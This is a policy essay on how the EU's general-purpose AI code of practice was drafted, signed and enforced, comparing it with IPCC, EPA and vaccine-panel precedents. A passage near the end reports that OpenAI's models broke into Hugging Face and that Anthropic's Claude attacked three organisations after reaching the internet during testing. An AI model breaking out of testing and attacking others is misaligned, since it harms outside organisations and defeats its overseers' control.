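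If this carries over to AI, a panel of providers would judge testing standards too harshly and a panel of professional evaluators too kindly. Private ratings reduce herding, but they can't remove biases members already have. The review also can't show which side is right. A surgeon may favour an operation because she has seen it work, and a provider may dislike a test because it is flawed.

### The rule behind the European code

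The European AI Office asked participants to look for "common ground", but the chairs synthesized their input into the code. Nobody voted, and no company could block a sentence as Saudi Arabia could at the IPCC. The closest thing to a vote was a plan to let only providers say at the closing meeting whether they expected to use the code.

The evidence from climate summaries applies to the code indirectly. De Pryck notes that IPCC scientists sometimes censor themselves because they know what governments will reject. The European chairs had a similar reason to leave out clauses that might stop important companies from signing.

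A chair could read the AI Office's wish to reflect submissions "as far as possible" as an instruction to find the middle of the comments, which would reward companies for exaggerating their objections. It would also favor complaints that many groups repeat, since a chair who counted submissions would give the same complaint from 40 trade associations 40 times the weight instead of considering the argument once. But the chairs also had to implement the law convincingly, which gave them a good reason to reject popular but weak arguments.

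A 2015 WHO guideline on sugar intake offers some evidence on consultations in which the drafters keep control. *Textual analysis of sugar industry influence* scored the guideline by comparing its vocabulary with submissions from the sugar industry and from public health groups. The score hardly changed between the draft (0.25) and the final version (0.24). But the words "low" and "moderate" became much more common, because the WHO had added descriptions of how weak the evidence was.

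Those caveats may have been accurate, but they also gave the industry something to quote. A score based on vocabulary would barely change if "must" became "should", though in a safety code that edit could matter more than everything else in the draft.

### How the International AI Safety Report treats disagreement

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the European working groups, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for the report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and it summarises research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses.

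The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, which give the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. A panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries and the UN comments on drafts. The chair has to seek consensus among the panel but decides if its members can't agree. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

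The writers must also explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree. In the interim version of May 2024, for example, they reported that experts variously thought slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress was possible, as Digital Scholarship's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition under similar rules. They state that the writing team, led by the chair, had "full discretion" over the content and that the panel gave only technical feedback. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the writers used reviewers' comments "where appropriate".

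They made two changes that affect how disagreement appears. The first was to add forecasts and more specific scenarios, which can show a range of opinion that an agreed sentence would hide. For instance, they treat it as plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The scientists who struggled with the Antarctic ice sheet could have done something similar.

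The other change was to limit the report to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which were in the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a new UN panel will consider the broader issues. This is reasonable, but it means panel members can't add footnotes on the topics left out. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, had already criticised the first edition for not explaining how the writers chose its risks.

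Four others who led the European code also contributed to the 2026 edition: Rishi Bommasani as a writer, Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake as advisers, and Markus Anderljung as an informal reviewer. If the code shows less of its drafters' disagreement than that edition does, the type of document explains this better than the people involved.

A report can say that experts disagree about whether to trust a test, but a code must say whether to run it, because a company about to release a model has to either run it or not. Drafters who can't agree are tempted to write that testing must be "appropriate", which both sides can accept because each expects its own interpretation to be adopted. The company interprets the word first, and the AI Office may object later if it has enough staff to spot a problem.

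Conditional duties are usually a better compromise. The drafters could require outside testing only if a company's own tests show that a model has passed a certain level of ability. They would still have to agree on the level, but that question is narrower, and evidence can help answer it.

### Published dissents and written reasons

A code can give companies one answer while its drafters publish their disagreements separately, as judges do. If four of the nine safety drafters had opposed the exemption for companies that fail to find an outside evaluator and had published a short dissent, whoever revises the code would know to examine that exemption first.

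The possibility of a public protest can also give drafters more bargaining power. De Pryck recounts that in 2014 governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from an IPCC summary. The scientists threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day. A drafter who can publish an objection has a milder threat than resignation, but can use it more than once.

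Dissents have two drawbacks. A company could quote a dissent to justify a lax reading of the clause or to lobby for its removal. Drafters may also compromise less if they can defend their position in public. The AI Office could reduce the first problem by stating that dissents do not affect what a clause means.

Allowing dissent would probably achieve little on its own. The IPCC permits minority reports on its summaries, but Hulme notes that participants rarely use them, and delegates generally prefer not to have their country named. If the AI Office published every drafter's written judgement on the most disputed clauses, nobody would have to single themselves out to disagree.

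Written reasons for rejecting comments would be even more useful, because they would cover arguments from hundreds of outsiders, not just disputes among a few selected experts. The AI Office's call for participants did not require the chairs to give such reasons. In medicine, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* recommends that organisers of consensus panels list what they changed or removed, when and why. It also notes that published examples of removed items are scarce.

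The chairs couldn't have replied to every submission individually, but many submissions presumably made the same points, so the chairs could have answered each important argument once. This would also have made it harder for them to settle a question by counting submissions.

Drafters can publish a reason that sounds better than the real one, but outsiders can still challenge it. If the chairs had justified the exemption by saying that competent evaluators were scarce, a testing company with available staff could have written back to dispute this.

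## The companies' power to refuse to sign

A company can refuse to sign a code even if the drafters have settled their own disagreements well. This is a small problem if the authority that appointed the chairs judges the code by its content. But if the authority judges it by who signs, the drafters have to limit the whole code to terms that every company whose signature the authority wants will accept, even if some companies would have accepted stricter ones.

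Nemitz and Oueslati argued in June 2025 that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies the "currency" of the code's success, so those companies could use the threat of not signing to dilute it. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a specialist on the AI Act at the non-profit The Future Society, knew the subject well, but both also wanted a strict code.

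### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed such offers in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their agenda-setter model, one party makes a proposal and the others must accept either it or a fixed alternative. Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get, the deciding voter prefers a budget of 5, and the budget will be 3 if voters reject the board's proposal. The voter dislikes 7 as much as 3, because both are 2 away from 5, so the board can get 7. If rejection would cut the budget to 1, the board can get 9.

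The board can get a budget of 9 approved without persuading anyone that 9 is good, as long as the voter likes the alternative even less.

A company deciding whether to sign a code is in the voter's position. Let s be the stringency of the code, q the stringency of the rules the company expects to face if it doesn't sign, and b the value of the legal certainty that comes with signing, measured on the same scale. The company signs if s is no greater than q + b. A chair who wants stringency c and needs the signature therefore sets s to the smaller of c and q + b.

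Suppose the chair wants 8 and legal certainty is worth 2:

| What the company expects if it refuses | q | Strictest text it will sign | What the chair writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate enforcement | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Binding rules | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The chair has the same opinions and evidence in all three rows. The text is twice as strong in the last row as in the first only because the company expects worse consequences if it refuses to sign.

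Chairs have little control over q, but the Commission has a lot. If it hires inspectors while the chairs are still drafting, and companies notice, the text can become stricter before any inspections begin. The safety chairs' request for more AI Office staff came too late to have this effect.

The Commission can also raise b. It told signatories that during the first year it would treat incomplete implementation as good faith rather than as a breach. Under its July 2025 guidelines, companies that refuse to sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission suggests in the guidelines that these companies compare their measures with the code's to show that nothing is missing. The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine. Nemitz and Oueslati expected a further benefit in American courts, where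 a judge might treat failure to follow the code as negligence.

Some of these benefits carry more risk than others. A company that knows what the law requires can plan better without harming the public. But if signatories get fewer checks, the Commission is accepting weaker supervision in exchange for stricter wording.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one company, but a code has many potential signatories. Suppose four companies all expect a fallback of 4 and value legal certainty at 0, 2, 2 and 4. The strictest texts they will sign are 4, 6, 6 and 8. If the chair needs all four signatures, the text can be no stricter than 4. A chair who can do without the first company can write 6, and the other three will sign. The first company then stays at its fallback of 4, which is what it would have done under the text that all four would sign.

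In this example, the last signature does not benefit the public as long as the AI Office enforces the fallback. The strongest argument for seeking it anyway is that a company willing to sign at 6 may refuse if it sees that a competitor will avoid the cost.

Chairs also don't know what a company will accept. Suppose the fallback is 4 and the company's limit is either 6 or 8. If the chair writes 6, the company will sign. If the chair writes 8 and there is a 70% chance that the company will accept, the average result is 6.8, because the company does 8 if it signs and 4 if it refuses. The chair should therefore write 8. But if the Commission counts the embarrassment of a refusal as a loss of another 3 points, its average falls to 5.9 and it will prefer 6. The chair and the Commission can therefore disagree about a clause even if they share the same view of AI risk.

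Concern for its reputation can push a company to sign or to refuse. Refusing publicly may worry its customers, but it may also please a government that dislikes European regulation.

More seriously, the formula assumes that companies will do what they sign. If they expect the AI Office to enforce the code as weakly as the law behind it, they may sign a text of 8 but act as if it were a 4. Weak enforcement would then produce a strict code that few companies follow, rather than a mild one. Signatories of the European code could reason this way in summer 2025, because the Commission could not fine them for another year.

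### Who threatened to refuse, and who signed

| Company | Position before signing or refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Announced in February 2025 that it would not sign | Refused |
| Google | Called the code a step in the wrong direction in early 2025 | Signed in full |
| Mistral | Asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act | Signed in full |
| Microsoft | Said after publication that it would probably sign, but had to read the documents | Signed in full |
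| OpenAI | Said soon after publication that it would sign | Signed in full |
| xAI | Criticised the rules outside the safety chapter | Signed only the safety chapter |

Meta announced its refusal months before the chairs finished. When it confirmed the decision in July, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Kaplan expected signing to reduce legal certainty, although the Commission was promising signatories more of it. In the formula, b was negative for Meta, so it would have refused even a text slightly milder than its fallback.

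Kaplan may have had a point. At the time, Meta released its main models for anyone to download, and a developer has much less control over a downloaded model than over one that runs on its own computers. A duty to monitor a model after release could therefore burden Meta more than OpenAI. But Meta first refused before anyone knew what the final clauses would be, so its refusal is poor evidence of whether they were workable.

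Google complained too, but it signed. When Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the decision at the end of July, he said he still feared the Act and the code would slow down AI in Europe. Google may never have seriously meant to refuse, or it may have been satisfied because the chairs had weakened some clauses in the meantime. Outsiders cannot tell which. During the drafting, the chairs could not know whether Google or Meta was bluffing either.

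Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sounded more cooperative. He welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. That same access made outsiders suspicious of the late drafts.

European companies applied a different kind of pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies asked for a two-year pause in applying important parts of the AI Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* notes that Mistral was among those asking for a delay and that the Commission declined. A pause that covered general-purpose models would have reduced q to almost nothing for two years. By declining, the Commission strengthened the chairs' bargaining position more than any argument about testing could have, although the text was nearly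 finished by then.

The companies' request had some chance of success, however. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for some "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months. The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change, but companies now know that the Act's deadlines can be postponed.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code, Bloomberg reported. Such a letter might lead American companies to expect that signing would hurt them politically, which lowers b. They might also expect their government to shield them from European fines, which lowers q. Nemitz and Oueslati thought some US companies were refusing to sign to show support for the administration.

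Many companies signed despite the letter, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The letter may have affected the code's text, because it arrived while the chairs were drafting and the Commission was worried about trade with the United States. No public record shows that a chair changed a clause because of it.

American opposition has continued. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Companies that read such reports are likely to lower their estimate of q.

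### How to read the list of signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral AI and IBM. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI separately.

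The number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, a provider without a systemic-risk model may adhere only to the basic duties on documentation and copyright. Many of the smaller signatories probably gave up nothing by accepting rules on systemic risk.

The list also has no large Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. Their absence seems to have caused much less concern in Brussels than Meta's. Which companies a code "needs" is a political judgement, and chairs who have to meet that need should at least ask the Commission to name the companies.

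xAI's partial signature suggests a way to limit the damage from a refusal. Because companies could sign the chapters separately, one that objected to the copyright rules did not have to reject the safety rules as well. Meta could presumably have done what xAI did. Since it did not, its objections probably went beyond copyright.

Meta did accept a later European code, on labelling AI-made content, according to De Biase (2026) in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. More than 180 organisations were on that code's first list of signatories, according to 高. Labelling a picture is a smaller commitment than letting outsiders test an unreleased model, so the two decisions are consistent with Meta weighing each code against its alternatives.

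### Could the Commission have done without signatures?

In 2025 the Commission had two ways to act without the companies' consent. It could approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply an EU law, and give it "general validity" across the Union. If the code was late or inadequate, the Commission could instead write common rules itself. A committee of member states' representatives would have voted on either measure, so the Commission also needed support from enough governments.

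Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to remember the first option and perhaps to adopt a stricter text than the companies wanted. They argued that companies that had not signed would then have to comply to access the European market. This probably overstates the effect, because Articles 53 and 55 let a provider use "alternative adequate means" of compliance. But approval would have made the code the obvious standard for judging those means, and so moved q closer to s.

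The option to give a code general validity no longer exists. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act showing the July 2026 amendments, marks the sentence that provided for it as deleted. The EU's lawmakers explained in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that approval was not strictly necessary, because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give companies a presumption of conformity. A company with that presumption can assume that it complies unless an authority shows otherwise.

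The lawmakers presented this as a simplification. It changed little for the existing code, which most leading companies had already signed, but it leaves the chairs who revise the code without one of the Commission's few credible threats.

Article 56 still allows common rules, but only if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. The authorities have already judged the present code adequate, so they would first have to reverse that judgment. The article's wording does not easily cover a failed revision, so a company that wants to block a stricter second edition may conclude that the first will stay in force.

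Providers can also turn to harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers may rely on a code only until the EU publishes such a standard, and following the standard, unlike following a code, gives them the presumption of conformity. A provider that dislikes the chairs' text can wait and try to influence the standard instead, which is easier for those that can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings.

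### The fallback since August 2026

For the first year, a company that ignored its duties risked little beyond bad publicity.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply, but the Commission cannot yet fine providers |
| July 2026 | The EU removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
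| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| October 2026 | The Commission discloses requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that attacked other organisations |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must also comply |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan. For the largest companies, 3% is far more than €15 million. Companies that build on a provider's model can now complain to the AI Office about missing documentation, and people who work with providers can report violations confidentially. These channels matter to a company considering refusing to sign, because the AI Office no longer has to find every problem itself.

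The requests of August 2026 may have changed the fallback more than the fines did. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concluded from the requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, a company that refuses faces roughly the same demands as one that signs. In the formula, q then equals s, so the company should sign whenever b is positive, however strict the text is.

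This would have helped the chairs a great deal if companies had believed it in early 2025. But while the code can guide the AI Office's reading of the Act, a company can still argue in court that a particular clause demands more than the Act does, an argument Kaplan has already made in public. Chairs who want to make refusal pointless should therefore link each clause to the duty in the Act that it implements.

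The first serious cases involve companies that did sign. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. Uuk writes that the Commission asked further questions in November, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

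*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. If it opens investigations, companies will learn that signing does not protect them from scrutiny. That could reduce b, but it would also raise q, because a Commission that investigates signatories will presumably investigate others.

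Two things still keep q low. The first is staffing. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit just before the new powers began. By the autumn the safety unit had about 40, far fewer than the 100 the chairs had wanted. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check.

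The second is the Act's exemption for research. Both attacks happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption does apply, a company that refuses to sign the code has very few obligations to the AI Office over what its models do before release. The chairs who revise the code will then find it hardest to get signatures for clauses on internal testing, although the events of 2026 suggest those clauses are badly needed.

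### What a refusal says about a clause

Supporters of seeking signatures argue that companies' willingness to sign is a rough measure of whether the rules are workable. A provider's engineers know what a test would cost and whether it can work, so if several careful companies would rather face fines than run it, something may be wrong with the test. Supporters also argue that if nobody signed the code, the AI Office would have to examine each company's own method of compliance, which 40 people could not do well.

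Critics reply that companies refuse strict rules even when the rules are workable. Every provider benefits if threatening not to sign gets an expensive clause removed, and it loses nothing by making the threat. A long list of signatures may therefore show only that the chairs asked for little.

Each view can be right about some companies, and sometimes both are right about the same company on different clauses. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases, because a company with a real technical problem and one with a weak fallback refuse at the same point. Chairs need to ask for something harder to fake than a refusal, such as having the company name the clause it cannot accept, give its evidence and state in writing the wording it would sign. If the chairs adopt that wording and the company then raises a new objection, they have learned that the clause was not the reason for its refusal.

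The Commission would have to support the chairs by saying early that it will publish the code even if an important company does not sign, and that it will judge that company against the same measures. Meta's refusal was a modest test of the first part of that promise. The Commission published the code without Meta, and the other large Western developers still signed.

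## Who appoints, overrules and replaces the chair

A company that can't persuade a chair can lobby the authority that appoints them. That authority can usually decline to reappoint the chair, change who serves with them or ignore what they write. If the lobbying succeeds, a chair with no company ties can lose the job without having had any contact with lobbyists. Conflict-of-interest rules don't address this, because they cover the chair's interests and not the pressures on the authority.

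Governments also replace chairs for reasons of their own, so a removal does not prove that industry was behind it.

### How Robert Watson lost the climate panel

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at the World Bank, became chair of the IPCC in 1997. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became US president, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo to the White House. It included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom-of-information law and published it in April 2002.

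That same month Watson stood for a second term. The US government backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and the member governments elected him by 76 votes to 49.

The memo proves that someone at ExxonMobil told the White House they wanted Watson removed, but not that the White House acted for that reason. The administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time, in March 2001, and might well have dropped an outspoken chair without prompting. It also waited more than a year, until Watson's term was ending. But it did follow another of the memo's suggestions, to bring in the congressional aide Harlan Watson, who became its chief climate negotiator in 2001.

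American support probably helped Pachauri, but nobody can say whether it decided the election. The United States had only one vote, and Watson would have won only if 14 of Pachauri's supporters had switched sides. Many developing countries also had their own reason to prefer Pachauri, since both previous chairs came from rich countries.

The IPCC's reports did not become milder after Pachauri replaced Watson as chair. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely" (a chance of at least 66%) that humans had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely" (at least 90%). Hundreds of scientists write the reports, which limits how much a new chair can change. The European code's chairs drafted the text themselves, so replacing one of them could have changed it far more.

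### Two committees on fine particles

The US Environmental Protection Agency must consult the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee when it reviews its limits on common pollutants. These pollutants include fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can get deep into the lungs. The main annual limit for fine particles had been 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air since 2012.

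In 2017 the agency barred scientists who held its research grants from sitting on its committees. It presented this as a conflict-of-interest rule, but it excluded many academics and left consultants with industry clients eligible. That year it also appointed Tony Cox, a risk analyst who had done work for industry groups, to chair the clean-air committee. In October 2018 it disbanded the panel of specialists who had been advising the committee on fine particles.

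Twenty of those specialists met anyway a year later, with support from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. After President Biden took office, the agency dismissed the whole official committee in March 2021 and appointed a new one, with Lianne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, as chair.

| Group | Chair | Advice on the annual limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|
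| Disbanded panel, October 2019 | Christopher Frey | Lower it to between 8 and 10 |
| Official committee, December 2019 | Tony Cox | No agreement to lower it |
| New official committee, March 2022 | Lianne Sheppard | Lower it: most members said 8 to 10, a minority 10 to 11 |

The agency kept the limit at 12 in December 2020 and lowered it to 9 in February 2024.

This resembles an experiment, because the same agency put the same question to different groups. The two 2019 groups met within three months of each other, so their disagreement must come from who was in each group, not from new research.

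But the comparison cannot separate the chair's influence from the members', because both changed together. Sheppard's 2022 committee might have given the same advice under Cox, since most of its members probably already thought that 12 was too high. Two members, James Boylan and Mark Frampton, served under both chairs, but that is too few to isolate a chair's influence, and by 2022 they had newer studies to read.

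The 2022 advice was not an independent check on the unofficial panel either, because Sheppard had been a member of that panel. An administrator who appoints her can make a good guess at what she will recommend, just as an earlier administrator could with Cox. The 2024 limit may therefore have resulted less from the committee's advice than from the election that changed who chose the committee. Frey's and Sheppard's groups seem to have had the better case on the health evidence, but how the agency chose advisers made it easy for opponents to dismiss either result as political.

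Cox and another dismissed adviser sued, arguing that the new committee was unbalanced, but the lawsuit did not stop the committee's work. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed the committee again.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine advisers

In the largest recent purge of an expert committee, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices on 9 June 2025. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and its recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers must cover at no cost. Kennedy said the committee would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*. His department said the aim was to restore public trust in vaccines (HHS, 2025).

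Kennedy justified dismissing the panel members by appealing to independence from industry. WBHM's *5 new members added to CDC vaccine advisory panel* reports that officials had already formally vetted those members to make sure they would not directly profit from any vote.

In March 2026, ruling in a lawsuit by medical groups, a federal judge compared the way Kennedy had chosen the replacements with the usual procedure (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The usual procedure took about two years and included a broad call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy announced his first appointees two days after the dismissals. Even if officials had started looking on the day he took office, they would have had less than four months.

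By the time of the ruling the committee had 15 members, and Murphy found that at most six had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. Murphy also found no evidence that another member, the paediatric cardiologist Kirk Milhoan, had relevant expertise. Kennedy had made Milhoan chair just before the meeting of 4 and 5 December 2025, as Serebrov reported in *Last-minute changes made ahead of ACIP meeting* (2025).

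At that meeting the committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending routine hepatitis B vaccination at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, and to leave the decision to parents. Milhoan had had little time to lead the committee, so its membership probably mattered much more than its chair. Three members voted against the change even though Kennedy had appointed the whole committee, so choosing the members makes an outcome likely but does not guarantee it.

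Kennedy and his officials also bypassed the committee. Two weeks before the dismissals, he ordered the CDC, without consulting the old members, to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without involving the new members. An authority that can ignore its advisers doesn't need to replace them, although replacing them makes its decisions look better supported.

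Murphy blocked 13 of the appointments, set aside three of the new committee's votes and halted the January changes. He relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires "fairly balanced" committees. In a 2020 case about the environmental agency's ban on its own grant holders, appeal judges had held that agencies must also avoid inappropriate influence by "the appointing authority". A chair with no industry ties could still face that influence. But Murphy ruled on the lack of balance alone and didn't decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence, so the ruling gives little guidance on how to prove it.

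The government appealed on 29 April, according to Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*. The government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) argued that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The CDC had meanwhile renewed the committee's charter with changes in wording. Georgetown CCF's *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) treats the changes as a glimpse of Kennedy's priorities.

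Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that, at the hearing on 6 October, the government contested only the part of the ruling that blocked the 13 appointees. Some of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained his legal power to block them. By then the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings, because it had too few members to vote and the government feared that the court would block any new members.

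The lawsuit stopped a badly chosen committee but didn't bring back a good one. It was also slow, with Murphy ruling nine months after the dismissals, as long as the European chairs had to write their entire code.

### What the Commission controlled

The European chairs had even less legal protection. Torchio and Goodger point out that there is no set procedure for drafting codes, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion. The Commission does not seem to have given the chairs a protected term or listed grounds for dismissing them. It chose them, set their deadlines, decided when the drafts came out and helped to judge the result.

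That final judgement was probably the least important of these powers. It came one day before the legal duties began, when rejecting the code would have left providers without guidance and amounted to admitting that the Commission's own process had failed. The Commission had to get any changes it wanted before the code was published on 10 July. Experts from the working groups found the process much less transparent in the months leading up to publication.

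No public record shows the Commission ordering the chairs to change a clause. It might not have needed to, because chairs can work out for themselves which clauses will delay a code or put off large companies. They may also agree with the authority that appoints them, and prefer a mild code that everyone signs to a strict one that arrives too late.

For a while, the Commission also depended on the chairs. By May 2025 the code was already late, and the Commission could hardly have found nine new safety experts and finished by August. If several chairs had threatened to resign over a clause, the Commission would have had to take the threat seriously. The chairs lost this leverage when they delivered the text, which completed their task. Since publication they have had no formal say over how anyone uses the code.

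### What became of the chairs' requests

The nine safety chairs' closing statement, published with the text in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mostly lists things the Commission still needed to do. The chairs had raised some of them before. They wrote that they had "clearly and repeatedly" told the AI Office how many providers they were drafting for, and that they had already recommended a procedure for updates.

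| What the chairs asked for in July 2025 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| A procedure for regular updates, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases | A review is due by 2027; the Commission does not seem to have published an emergency procedure |
| Systemic-risk duties for only about 5 to 15 providers | The legal threshold is still 10^25 operations, though providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk |
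| A dedicated channel for whistleblowers | The AI Office opened one in November 2025 |
| 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall | The safety unit had about 40 people by autumn 2026 |
| A foresight unit to follow the most advanced AI | The Commission does not seem to have created one |

The chairs also wanted the AI Office to engage more with other governments, a request too vague to check.

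The whistleblower channel is the clearest success. It accepts anonymous reports, as the chairs wanted, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. This request was also one of the easier ones to meet, because the Commission could set up a secure channel without hiring dozens of specialists or reopening a political argument about who must follow the rules.

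The chairs had wanted a recruitment team that approaches candidates directly, much higher pay for technical experts and faster hiring. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind this way. The Commission has to hire under EU staff rules, so its slow progress on staffing may reflect those rules more than reluctance, but the reason makes no difference to a provider deciding how carefully to follow the code.

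The code's scope also affects whether its duties are reasonable. The chairs wrote them for a handful of very large companies. If a full round of testing cost €2 million per model, that would be trivial for Google but could ruin a company with 30 employees. If the threshold eventually captures hundreds of models, as the estimates cited by the chairs suggest, a sound clause could become unreasonable even if its wording stays the same. The Commission would then have good grounds to relax the clause for everyone, including the companies the chairs had in mind, so it can overrule the chairs by leaving the threshold unchanged.

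The missing foresight unit is harder to judge. The chairs complained that AI Office staff were capable but always working to urgent deadlines, so following the latest developments was "nobody's job". The scientific panel of 60 experts can do some of this work, because the AI Act lets it alert the AI Office to systemic risks. But its members have other jobs, and an outside panel can't replace staff who see providers' confidential reports every day.

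### Who interprets and revises the code

A signatory that wants to know what "adequate" access for an outside evaluator means has to ask the AI Office, not the people who chose the word. In the safety chapter, signatories accept that they must read it together with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act, and in light of the chapter's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code.

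It makes sense for the regulator to interpret the rules it enforces, because companies need answers they can rely on and thirteen volunteers could not keep answering their questions for years. But under this arrangement signatories meet regularly with the AI Office, while the drafters have no such meeting. If the office gradually settles on a lenient reading of a disputed clause, the drafters have no official opportunity to object.

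The AI Office will also lead the review, since the Act makes it responsible for encouraging and facilitating revisions. The chairs asked for independent experts to take part but thought the review could be lighter than the original nine-month process. WITNESS backed a call to update the three chapters separately, almost as three codes, which would at least keep a dispute over copyright from delaying fixes to the safety rules.

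The Commission does not seem to have named anyone to chair the revision. It has used independent experts again for its code on labelling AI-made content, so it may well do the same here. It could also have its own staff draft the text and only consult experts. That would probably be faster, and the drafters would know what providers had disclosed to the AI Office. But it would end the separation between drafting and enforcement, and companies could then press for a weaker text and weaker enforcement in the same meeting.

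If the Commission does appoint chairs, the 2025 group are obvious candidates. Any of them who hopes to lead the next edition has a reason not to criticise the Commission too sharply now, an incentive much like Watson's. The closing statement suggests that the nine were not very worried about this in July 2025.

### The AI envoy

In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI, an advisory role (Haeck, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, 2026). The choice was more controversial because it came only weeks after Siemens had helped to roll back parts of the AI Act, according to Stan's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (2026).

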